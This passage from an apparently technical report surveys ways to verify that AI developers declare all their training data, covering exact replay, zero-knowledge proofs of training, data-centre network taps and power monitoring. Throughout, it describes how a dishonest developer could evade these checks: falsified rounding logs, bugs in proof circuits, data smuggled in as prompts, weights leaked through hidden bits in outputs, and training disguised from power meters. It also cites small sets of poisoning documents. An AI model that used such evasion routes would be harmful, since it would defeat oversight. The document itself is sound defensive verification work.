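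With unoptimised code, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it did without rounding and logging, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log is a bigger problem, at about 20 megabytes per GPT-2 step and 96 per ResNet-50 step after compression. This is far less than the 2.78 gigabytes that Jia and colleagues' method would need to save GPT-2's weights at each step. But the log grows with the number of tokens, and each GPT-2 step covered only 512. At that rate, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run of 8.8 billion tokens would produce more than 300 terabytes of logs, for a model whose weights fit in half a gigabyte.

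The auditor needs very little of what the trainer logs. At each step, it had to correct only about 25 roundings out of hundreds of millions of logged values for ResNet-50, and about 21 out of tens of millions for GPT-2. When both sides rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits, the auditor had nothing to correct and the models were just as accurate, but training took longer. The trainer has to log every rounding because nobody can yet reliably predict which ones will matter.

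A dishonest trainer might also falsify the log. If it knew which GPU the auditor would use, it could choose the direction of each doubtful rounding, and 25 such choices in one step allow more than 33 million combinations. Srivastava and colleagues reply that all the resulting models would still come from the declared data, so the trainer could not insert a backdoor of its choice. This is a good answer for detecting undeclared data, because the trainer could choose among many honest-looking runs but could not add a document to any of them. It would also have to carry out each run to see the result.

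### Fixing the order of addition

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) avoids the log by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Its software library, RepOps, replaces the usual kernels. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps calculates different entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another. Any GPU that follows the standard rules for 32-bit arithmetic then gets the same result.

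This slows training because the GPU can no longer split up a long sum. A version of Llama with 1 billion weights took 67% longer to train on an A100, and almost five times as long on a T4, an older and smaller chip. Fine-tuning a version with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training, but developers often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, so the slowdown would be greater compared with normal practice. RepOps also works on only one GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to work across many GPUs but have not built that version.

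They still prefer RepOps to the rounding log, because nothing guarantees that the differences between two GPUs will stay within the digits that rounding removes. RepOps also has no log to store or send.

The rest of their system settles disputes. A client gives the same job to two or more companies, and gets the right answer if at least one of them is honest. If the final hashes differ, a referee asks each company for the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints and finds the first disagreement. The companies then re-run only that twentieth of the training, with more frequent checkpoints, and continue in this way until they reach a single step. They repeat

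$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{1}{20^3} + \dots \approx 5.3\%$$

of the training in total. Within the disputed step, they hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if necessary, recomputes it. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The search could also show how a company cheated. If one company had slipped an extra document into a batch, the first disagreement would be over an input, and the referee could check that input against the declared dataset. But the system needs a second, honest run. Under a treaty, the verifier would have to do that run itself, or at least replay a sample of the segments.

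### Imitating the prover's GPU

Hawkeye lets the prover keep its normal kernels by having the verifier imitate the prover's GPU. Badash and colleagues, who include two of the rounding log's three inventors, criticise the log for the storage it needs and RepOps for being slow.

Researchers tested how many digits an NVIDIA Tensor Core keeps by having it add 1, −1 and a very small number. The first two cancel, so the answer should be the small number. But if that number is too small for the Tensor Core to hold alongside a 1, it disappears and the answer is 0. They tried smaller and smaller numbers and found that the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, keeps 24 binary digits and the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, keeps 25. Other tests showed that an Ampere Tensor Core adds eight products to the running total and then another eight, while a Hopper one adds all sixteen together.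 Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Badash and colleagues built these rules into a simulator that runs on a CPU. It exactly reproduced all 100,000 random 16-by-16 matrix multiplications they tried, and they also report complete success with 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The simulator covers the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that RepOps doesn't support. It doesn't slow the prover down or require extra storage from the prover, and the verifier only needs to know which GPU the prover used.

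Badash and colleagues have not yet reproduced a whole model with their simulator. Attention and some other operations need more reverse engineering. The simulator also can't recover the order in which threads finished, so the prover would still have to use deterministic kernels for operations such as the backward pass of attention. Badash and colleagues consider a slow CPU acceptable because an auditor repeats a computation only once, but a segment of a frontier run can contain weeks of work for many GPUs. The simulator would be more useful to a referee who only had to recompute a single disputed operation.

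### The cost in large training runs

A verifier who has the same model of GPU as the prover needs neither RepOps nor a simulator. The prover only has to use deterministic kernels and record its configuration. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured how much this slows training a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s.

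| Length of each text (tokens) | Ordinary step (ms) | Deterministic step (ms) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 | 540.3 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 | 1,038.0 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 | 1,222.0 | 8.2% |

Almost all the extra time comes from the backward pass of attention, which takes 23% to 82% longer in deterministic mode, and the slowdown grows with text length. Matrix multiplication adds only about 0.8%. For a $100 million training run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the extra cost at $1.6 million to $8.2 million, assuming the percentages hold for a much larger model.

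In that test, each GPU processed different texts. Developers of the largest models often add tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share each matrix multiplication and sum their partial results at every layer. On the fast links inside a server, NVIDIA's usual method for this sum did not give repeatable results for messages above 128 megabytes. The two settings that gave repeatable results reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

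These are losses in communication speed, and nobody has measured how much they slow training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say at one point that even the better setting could add 6% to 10% to each step, but elsewhere that the effect is probably small because the GPUs can calculate while they communicate. They expect that a purpose-built kernel, which no one has written yet, would remove the loss, because the number of GPUs and the size of the messages stay the same throughout a run.

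Production systems provide some evidence that exact repeatability can slow training very little. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on its own model, describes deterministic kernels for the whole of training "with minimal performance overhead", but gives no percentage. In the backward pass of attention, each processor on the GPU writes its partial sums to its own area of memory, and a later step adds them in a fixed order. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few parts of the network. Several GPUs may then write to the same place at once, so DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sending GPU a separate area. The company did this work to find bugs and explain sudden jumps in the loss, which suggests that some developers would adopt determinism even if no one required it.

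*Native Interaction Models* (2026), a technical article, gives a "reported" overhead of under 5% for the American company Thinking Machines to make a model's calculations in training match those in use bit for bit. This is slightly different from making training repeatable, and the figure is second-hand. The approach comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), and the first public versions were much slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the original code lost 61.5% of its performance and LMSYS's version lost 34.35%. Both figures are for running a model, not training one.

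An overhead below 10% therefore looks realistic when both sides have the same hardware, but no one has published a figure for a frontier run that uses tensor parallelism.

### Faults and software updates

Engineers have a more basic objection, which is that an exact replay fails if a single component varies, and a training system has thousands of components that developers keep changing. Srivastava and colleagues ran into this problem when different GPUs, given the same seed, produced different random numbers whenever the program generated more than 40,960 at once. The log couldn't correct this because rounding wasn't the cause, so they had to rewrite part of the model's code.

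Software updates cause similar problems. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its chips, says that a repeat run needs the same hardware, software, seed and settings. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tested which changes affect the results of a model in use. The results were identical as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Small firmware differences had no effect, but major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

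However, the verifier only needs to run the software version that the prover used, so new versions don't have to match old ones. The prover could archive each version and record the checkpoint at which it switched, and the verifier could replay each segment with the version used for it. The verifier would still have to keep old GPUs working or write a simulator for each new generation.

A missed source of variation makes honest replays fail, but it does not help undeclared data pass. A prover can look for such sources by running a few steps twice before training starts. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem" and says the main question is which parts need it and what must be given up to get it. An agreement could also make the prover responsible for keeping its runs repeatable, so that a pattern of bugs that helped it avoid checks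 would count against it.

Chip faults are harder to deal with because a GPU occasionally produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one such fault per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 100 to 1,000 faults in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. If these fell at random across 1,000 segments, between a tenth and nearly two thirds of the segments would contain a fault. Those segments would fail an exact replay even if the prover was honest.

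The referee's search wouldn't resolve a mismatch caused by a random fault, because the search depends on the prover repeating its own work, and the fault won't recur. The prover could run every segment twice and redo any that differed, but this would double the compute needed for training. Otherwise the verifier has to excuse some failed segments, which brings back a tolerance in another form. A dishonest prover could then claim that a few steps of undeclared training were a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem. More frequent hashes would confine each unexplained mismatch to a few steps, leaving less room for hidden data.

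### Data produced during training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The prover can't commit to these answers in advance.

The prover can commit to everything that determines the model's answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the prover fix the random seeds and the settings for choosing each word. The weights at that moment then determine the answers, so a verifier can regenerate them and compare them with the ones the prover used. A document that the prover had added to the answers would not match any of the regenerated ones.

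This requires answer generation to be exactly repeatable, which it usually isn't. Developers tend to generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. The program that generates the answers also handles many requests at once, and may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If this changes one word of an answer, the rest may change too. Allowing a tolerance when comparing answers helps little, because two answers that diverge at the tenth word may be completely different from there on.

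The kernels from Thinking Machines solve the second problem by giving the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels with the same property. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a reinforcement learning run on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, in which the generating and training programs agreed bit for bit. When the two programs used different kernels, the model earned lower rewards over 100 steps, so developers may have their own reason to want exact agreement. *Detent* (2026) also achieves exact agreement, at close to normal speed. It lets the software choose among several kernels as usual but prevents the batch from influencing the choice.

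Regenerating answers one token at a time would be slow. If the prover saved the answers, a verifier could instead feed each one through the model in a single pass and check that the seed would have produced every token. For this to work, the model would have to calculate identical probabilities whether it was processing a complete answer or generating one. *Native Interaction Models* describes doing this by processing attention in fixed blocks of 4,096 tokens in both cases.

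The verifier also has to check the scores. If a fixed rule sets them, such as checking whether a program passes its tests, the prover can include the rule in the record. If another model sets them, undeclared data in that model's training could influence the main model, so the scoring model needs its own training record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed rule can score. They have not yet built this extension of their proposal.

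Some training data comes from outside the system, such as ratings by people or web pages that the model opens while working on a task. Replaying the training run cannot regenerate this data, so the prover would have to save and hash it as it arrived. The verifier could then inspect it like any other declared data. But a prover who controlled the source could still look at the current weights before choosing what to send.

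## The case for cryptographic proof of training

Replay works only if the prover trusts the verifier with its secrets, or if both sides trust the same computers. Supporters of cryptographic proof want to avoid both requirements. The prover would do the checking itself and send the verifier a zero-knowledge proof, a file that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier would rely on mathematics and published software rather than on a chipmaker.

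### What a proof of training states

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined the statement to be proved. The prover publishes a commitment $c_D$ to its dataset, a commitment $c_M$ to the trained model, and a description of the training algorithm $L$, including the architecture, batch size and number of steps. It then proves that it knows a dataset $D$ and a model $M$ for which

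$$\mathrm{Com}(D) = c_D, \qquad \mathrm{Com}(M) = c_M, \qquad M = L(D)$$

where $\mathrm{Com}$ is the commitment function. In words, these weights result from running this algorithm on the committed data. The verifier never sees $D$ or $M$.

To make the proof, the prover first turns the training into a long list of equations between whole numbers, called constraints. In the one-weight example, suppose the prover stores every number in thousandths. The weight of 0.50 becomes 500, the average gradient of 2 becomes 2,000, and the step size of one hundredth becomes 10. Multiplying the last two gives 20,000, which the prover must divide by 1,000 to get back to thousandths. Proof systems can add and multiply but have no operation for rounded division, so the prover supplies the answer and the constraints check it. To divide $a$ by $c$ and round to the nearest whole number $b$, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica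 and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use

$$2a + c = 2c \cdot b + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

With $a$ = 20,000 and $c$ = 1,000, the only solution is $b$ = 20 and $r$ = 1,000. The new weight is 500 − 20 = 480, or 0.48. A prover who had secretly trained on the fifth example would have a weight of 470, which breaks a constraint.

Training a neural network produces an enormous number of these equations. The prover commits to all the intermediate values, and the verifier sends random challenges that the prover could almost never answer correctly if an equation were false. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. One of them, sumcheck, lets a verifier check a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. It suits matrix multiplication because each entry in the result is a long sum. For functions such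 as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand. Checking a finished proof takes milliseconds to seconds, so the prover does nearly all the work.

### From logistic regression to 13 billion weights

Garg and colleagues built a working proof-of-training system for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that sorts inputs into classes. Their dataset had 262,144 records of 1,024 numbers each, about 4 GB. Ordinary training took about one second. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds of checks on the data and a preparatory phase that they didn't time. This was still a large advance, since an earlier attempt at a linear model had run out of memory with 2,000 data points.

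Proofs for neural networks followed in 2024. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed up to 328 seconds to prove one training step on one image for MobileNet v2, a small image classifier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for the classifier VGG-11.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) extended the method to large language models. It covers low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving one step took about 250 seconds on an A100. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on *VeriLoRA*, estimate that this is roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When they tested *VeriLoRA* on a model of that size with 2,048-token inputs, proving a step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has. *Verifiable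 Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but the figure is hard to compare because, according to Xia and colleagues, the paper doesn't give its model's size.

At 250 seconds a step, one GPU could prove a 1,000-step fine-tuning run in just under three days, which a company might accept. But training a frontier model from scratch updates every weight, uses much larger batches and takes far more steps.

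Two methods save computation by proving less, but neither can rule out undeclared training data. Liang and colleagues prove only how well a finished model scores on texts that the verifier chooses after the prover has committed to the weights. The main operations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, regardless of how long training lasted, but the proof doesn't cover the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to a particular dataset without proving how the training was done.

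### Why older systems prove a different calculation

The older training proofs don't describe exactly what a GPU computed. Proof systems work in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wraps around at a large prime. Addition in the field is exact, and its order doesn't affect the result. Researchers therefore convert models to fixed-point numbers, such as the thousandths in the example above, but GPUs train in floating point.

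Fixed-point training can work, but rounding has to be handled carefully. In an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, a network has to turn the values 500 and 1,000 into shares of their total. The right answers are one third and two thirds, but dividing each by 1,500 and rounding gives 0 and 1. They avoid this by scaling the values up again before dividing. With enough precision, their image classifiers were only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ones trained in 32-bit floating point.

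A developer has to train in fixed point for such a proof to apply to its weights. If it trained in floating point and proved a fixed-point version of the run afterwards, the two sets of weights would differ. The verifier would again have to allow for some difference, which could conceal the effect of a small undeclared dataset.

Proving the floating-point calculation directly takes a lot of computation because the prover can't use a standard shortcut for checking matrix products. To check that a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, a verifier can choose a random vector $v$ and test whether $A(Bv) = Cv$, which takes far fewer multiplications than computing $AB$. In floating point, the two sides add numbers in different orders and round differently, so even a correct product fails the test.

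### The June 2026 architecture

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to keep the GPU's own number formats and save work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the training. They have designed this system but not yet built it.

Before training, the prover publishes

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, R(D) \,\|\, R(W_0)\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $R$ is the root of a Merkle tree, $W_0$ is the set of starting weights, and $\|$ joins strings together. The specification lists every operation in a training step, the number formats, the order of addition and the seed that assigns examples to batches. It stays secret, so unlike Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method, this one doesn't reveal the model's architecture. The verifier then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the prover proves that it has carried out one training step on them as specified. This ties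 the secret specification to a real computation.

At every training step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer. The hashes form a chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so the prover can't later insert or reorder steps. A network tap also hashes the traffic between servers. Without the tap, all the evidence would come from the prover, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

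The verifier commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the prover must justify. The prover then loads the stored weights for a chosen step, repeats the step on its GPUs and passes the results to a public checker. The checker runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly.

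Suppose a network has two layers on two servers, and the seed selects one number in the first layer's output. The prover supplies that number, along with the row of inputs and the column of weights that produced it. The checker confirms that these match the published hashes and recomputes the number with the specified rounding. It also confirms that the result appears in the right place in the message the tap recorded. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and doesn't see any of the numbers.

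For most matrix multiplications, the checker recomputes 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. Sampling could easily miss a single wrong entry, but an undeclared example would presumably change nearly every entry of a gradient. The sampling of training steps is weaker, because a prover who trains on undeclared data in only one step will probably escape detection.

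### The claimed cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Only the largest part of this added cost is based on a measurement of training.

| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and applied to one with 405 billion |
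| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised code; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Making the proofs | About 0.33% | Estimate based on an assumed proving speed |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their 0.33% overhead with an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Most of the difference comes from proving much less. By their figures, a proof covering every layer of one step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. In a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000, so the proof would cost 14 times as much as the step, even though it checks only a sample of the entries. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion. They keep the overhead to 0.33% by proving only ten full steps and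 about 10,600 smaller pieces.

A verifier checking training data would probably need more proofs than one checking total computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose limits on total computation as their first use because a larger model or a longer run leaves obvious traces. They say that claims about the content of the data need closer to 500 full-step proofs, which would cost about $7 million and bring the total overhead to roughly 9% to 17%.

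Even that estimate may be too low. It allows about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, and assumes that every sum is rounded to the nearest value. But Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Tensor Cores don't round this way. A proof for an H100 would have to copy the chip's arithmetic or it would reject honest results, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that each kind of GPU needs its own version. They also base their count on 2,048 tokens at a time. Each weight's gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so checking a gradient takes more work as batches grow.

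Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. Their estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, where they say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the system. *VeriLoRA* has proved it in fixed point, but nobody has done so in native floating point for a language model with even a million weights. The 36 months are therefore better read as a research target than as a delivery date.

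The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. It wouldn't cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several data centres. The taps also can't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same server. Some of the largest models would therefore be outside its scope.

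### What a proof shows about undeclared data

If a prover proved every training step in the GPU's own arithmetic, the proof would allow no numerical discrepancy, so training on even one undeclared document would make it fail. The verifier would get the precision of an exact replay without seeing the data.

The guarantee covers only the training done from the starting weights onward. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the prover commit to those weights, but their basic design doesn't prove that the weights are untrained, so a prover could start from a model that had already learned from undeclared data. They leave a proof of the weights' origin to a later version. Shavit's rule that starting weights must come from a short public seed would also help if the prover had to prove that the committed weights came from that seed.

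A more basic problem is that the verifier doesn't know what is in the committed dataset. A prover who wants to train on forbidden documents can include them in the dataset before hashing it. The proof will still be valid, because the model did result from the committed data. In a replay, the verifier or a trusted computer would have the files to search, but with a zero-knowledge proof the verifier has only a hash, so the prover must separately prove any claim about the contents.

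Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add a second stage for this purpose. An auditor chooses a function of the data and weights, and the prover publishes the result with a proof that it computed the function on the committed files. In their copyright audit, the function tested whether any training image closely resembled a copyright holder's image. The audit cost $108 for 1,020 images, or about 10 cents each. At that price, auditing a billion documents would cost about $100 million. The method also finds only what the similarity test can detect, and it does not protect against data designed to corrupt the model.

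Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would run a public classifier on a random sample, which can show that the share of prohibited material is probably below some limit. This takes much less computation but can easily miss a small prohibited dataset. The 250 harmful documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of its training text. If all the documents were about the same length, the prover would have to classify nearly 3 million randomly chosen documents for a 99% chance of including at least one of the 250.

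An auditor with a list of permitted data does not need to recognise bad documents. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to the records it has authorised, and an auditor checks each training record against that set without seeing its contents. Each check adds a 20-kilobyte proof and 4.5 milliseconds, however large the dataset is. A billion documents would therefore need 20 terabytes of proofs. So far the system handles only linear and logistic regression with up to 23 features. It would suit a developer that trained only on licensed books, which could be listed, better than one that collected text from across the web.

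A proof about one training run can't show that the prover carried out no others. A prover could train a model honestly, prove that it did so, and give users a different one. Garg and colleagues point out that the verifier can also ask for proof that an answer came from the committed model, which would expose the switch. This check would miss a second model that the prover kept for its own use, because the verifier would have no answers from it to check.

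### Errors in proof circuits

A proof is reliable only if its circuit, the set of constraints that describes the computation, is correct. *zkFuzz* (2025), a tool for testing circuits, looks for circuits that accept false statements because they have too few constraints, and circuits that reject true statements because they have too many constraints or the wrong ones.

In the one-weight example, suppose a programmer forgets to require that $r$ lie between 0 and $2c$. The prover who secretly used the fifth example needs the weight to fall by 30, so it sets $b$ to 30. The equation then requires $r$ to be −19,000, which in a finite field is another whole number, so the proof passes, falsely showing that the declared batch leads to 0.47. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) illustrates the same kind of bug with a circuit that accepts 3 + 1 = 7.

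Real systems contain such bugs. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them, including some that could make a system reject valid computations. One bug in RISC Zero earned a $50,000 bounty, although auditors had already examined the software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use RISC Zero as their reference implementation and would add eight specialised circuits, each of which could contain new bugs.

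Sharma found and corrected a flaw in the check for linear regression that could have let false proofs through. However, the system commits to the training data in two formats, and nothing yet forces both commitments to contain the same data. A prover might therefore be able to train on one dataset and pass the authorisation check with another.

Bugs in the proof circuits are hard to notice in use because the prover's data stays secret. If a dishonest prover exploited a bug, the verifier would see a valid proof and have no data to compare it with. Publishing the circuits would let rival states test them independently, and a prover that had kept the files it hashed could redo old proofs after a bug was fixed. But a state that found a bug first might prefer to exploit it rather than report it.

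## The case for monitoring the data centre from outside

Most of the evidence in a replay or a cryptographic proof comes from the prover. A verifier could collect its own evidence by surrounding the chips with separate devices that record what enters the data centre, what leaves it and how much power it draws. Nobody would then have to trust the chips or their firmware. Cankaya argues in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that such a system needs only "trust in physics and basic cryptography".

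This approach also works with GPUs that developers already own, and much of the equipment is commercially available. The German stock exchange, for example, uses network taps to keep a precise record of trading.

### Hashing traffic at the boundary

A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable. On an optical cable, a passive splitter can do this by sending part of the light down a second fibre. The splitter has no software to attack, and both sides can inspect it.

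Cankaya and colleagues specified a "Secure Gateway Device" that uses such splitters at the point where traffic enters and leaves a data centre. A separate gateway first removes the encryption that protected the traffic on the internet. The device then does three things:

- It overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because a prover could hide messages there. The new values are random. The prover and the verifier each commit to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
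- It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
- It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier. The prover keeps the contents.

Each side has to trust only its own processors. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and a splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. Each hash should cover at least about ten tokens, since the verifier could guess the contents of a shorter message by hashing every likely combination of words.

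Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must supply the original data for those hashes to a secure cluster, which replays the declared computation and checks that it produces the recorded output. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Storage looks affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs serving a language model would need to keep about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost €22.5 million, less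 than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

### What the boundary record shows about training data

The device hashes incoming as well as outgoing traffic, which could help detect undeclared data. If every incoming hash has to match part of the declared dataset or some other declared input, any undeclared data in that traffic would produce a hash with no match.

Random checks would not be enough to catch a small number of harmful documents. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained saw roughly a terabyte of text containing 250 harmful documents, and 3,200 random checks would have only about a 0.5% chance of hitting any of them.

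However, the verifier can check all incoming data rather than a sample, because comparing a file with its hash involves no training. A secure computer could hash the whole declared dataset in the order it arrived and compare every hash with the tap's record. A single undeclared document would leave a hash in the tap's record that matched nothing in the declared dataset. Cankaya and colleagues cite a small hashing circuit that processes about 34 gigabits a second. At that rate, hashing a terabyte would take about four minutes.

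This would give the verifier a complete list of what entered the data centre, but not of what the prover trained on. A data centre that serves customers receives a huge number of free-form messages. A prover could pose as a customer, send the 250 documents as prompts and later train on them. The record would show them as declared prompts. The boundary record would be much stronger evidence at a site used only for training, where the prover would have to justify each incoming file. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of information hidden in incoming messages to future work.

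Data may also already be inside the data centre when monitoring starts. A verifier could try to erase it by filling all the memory and drives with random numbers, then asking for randomly chosen parts back within a time limit. A machine that still held other data would not have room for all the numbers. In a first test by Amodo Design, an engineering company, wiping one rack of servers took about 24 hours and could have left about 110 terabytes untouched, in spare drive capacity that ordinary software can't reach. The 250 documents would take up less than two megabytes of that space. It might be simpler to keep drives out of the racks.

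Models can also generate training data inside the data centre. For example, a prover could load a declared model, have it write thousands of examples of a hidden behaviour and train another model on them. No training text would cross the boundary, so the verifier would have to replay the training or record traffic inside the building.

Finally, the record is complete only if the taps cover every route. A visitor could carry in far more than two megabytes on a memory card, and radio signals and power lines can carry data too. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* therefore proposes that both sides continuously monitor who enters the building and which devices they touch, and use sensors to detect suspicious radio and sound. Training spread over several data centres adds long cables that are hard to guard. A commenter on the overview suggested that monitoring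 might still work if it covered all the sites and every hash leaving one site had to match a hash arriving at another.

Outgoing traffic has a different weakness, because a prover could use it to smuggle out a secretly trained model. Exact replay would prevent this, but when replay isn't exact, the verifier has to accept small differences in a model's answers, and the prover can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover can hide about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

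### Taps inside the data centre

A verifier who can't rely on monitoring the boundary alone could add taps inside the data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps inside would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably record only random samples because the traffic is so heavy.

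The most useful place to monitor for undeclared training data is the storage network, which connects the GPUs' servers to the shared drives. A tap there would record which datasets the servers read and which weights they load or save. It could expose an undeclared file that arrived before monitoring began, or one that a model generated and the prover saved. It would miss data that never left a single server.

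Sampling is again a problem for small datasets, but training text takes up little space compared with checkpoints, which can run to terabytes each. If the prover had to send all training text over a separate cable, a tap might be able to hash every byte. Cankaya notes that physically separating kinds of traffic would make each easier to monitor.

Tapping the compute network, which carries gradients between GPUs, would reveal large secret runs that depend on it, but this network would be harder to tap. Short links inside a rack often use copper, and passive splitters don't work on copper. The companies that make the switches or signal boosters would have to change their products, and Cankaya expects this to take at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

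### Power and telemetry

A verifier can also measure the chips' electricity use. In each training step, GPUs use a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients. This cycle repeats about once a second, so a large training run makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a fairly regular rhythm that running a finished model for users does not produce.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. The pace of real training varies as parts overheat or slow down, so the paper borrowed a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone whose pitch drifts. The method detected at least 96% of openly run training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings of other work. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

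They also tested eight ways to hide training. The most successful one escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but monitoring over a full day detected at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, runs hidden this way needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same loss.

All these recordings were simulated. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. More importantly for small datasets, the simulated data centre normally had four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background, which the test treated as permitted. The method detects changes in the main workload, so a prover could fine-tune a model on undeclared data without triggering it.

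A sensor on each GPU is far more sensitive. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The detector was fitted only to the declared work (running a model and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared work, after a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

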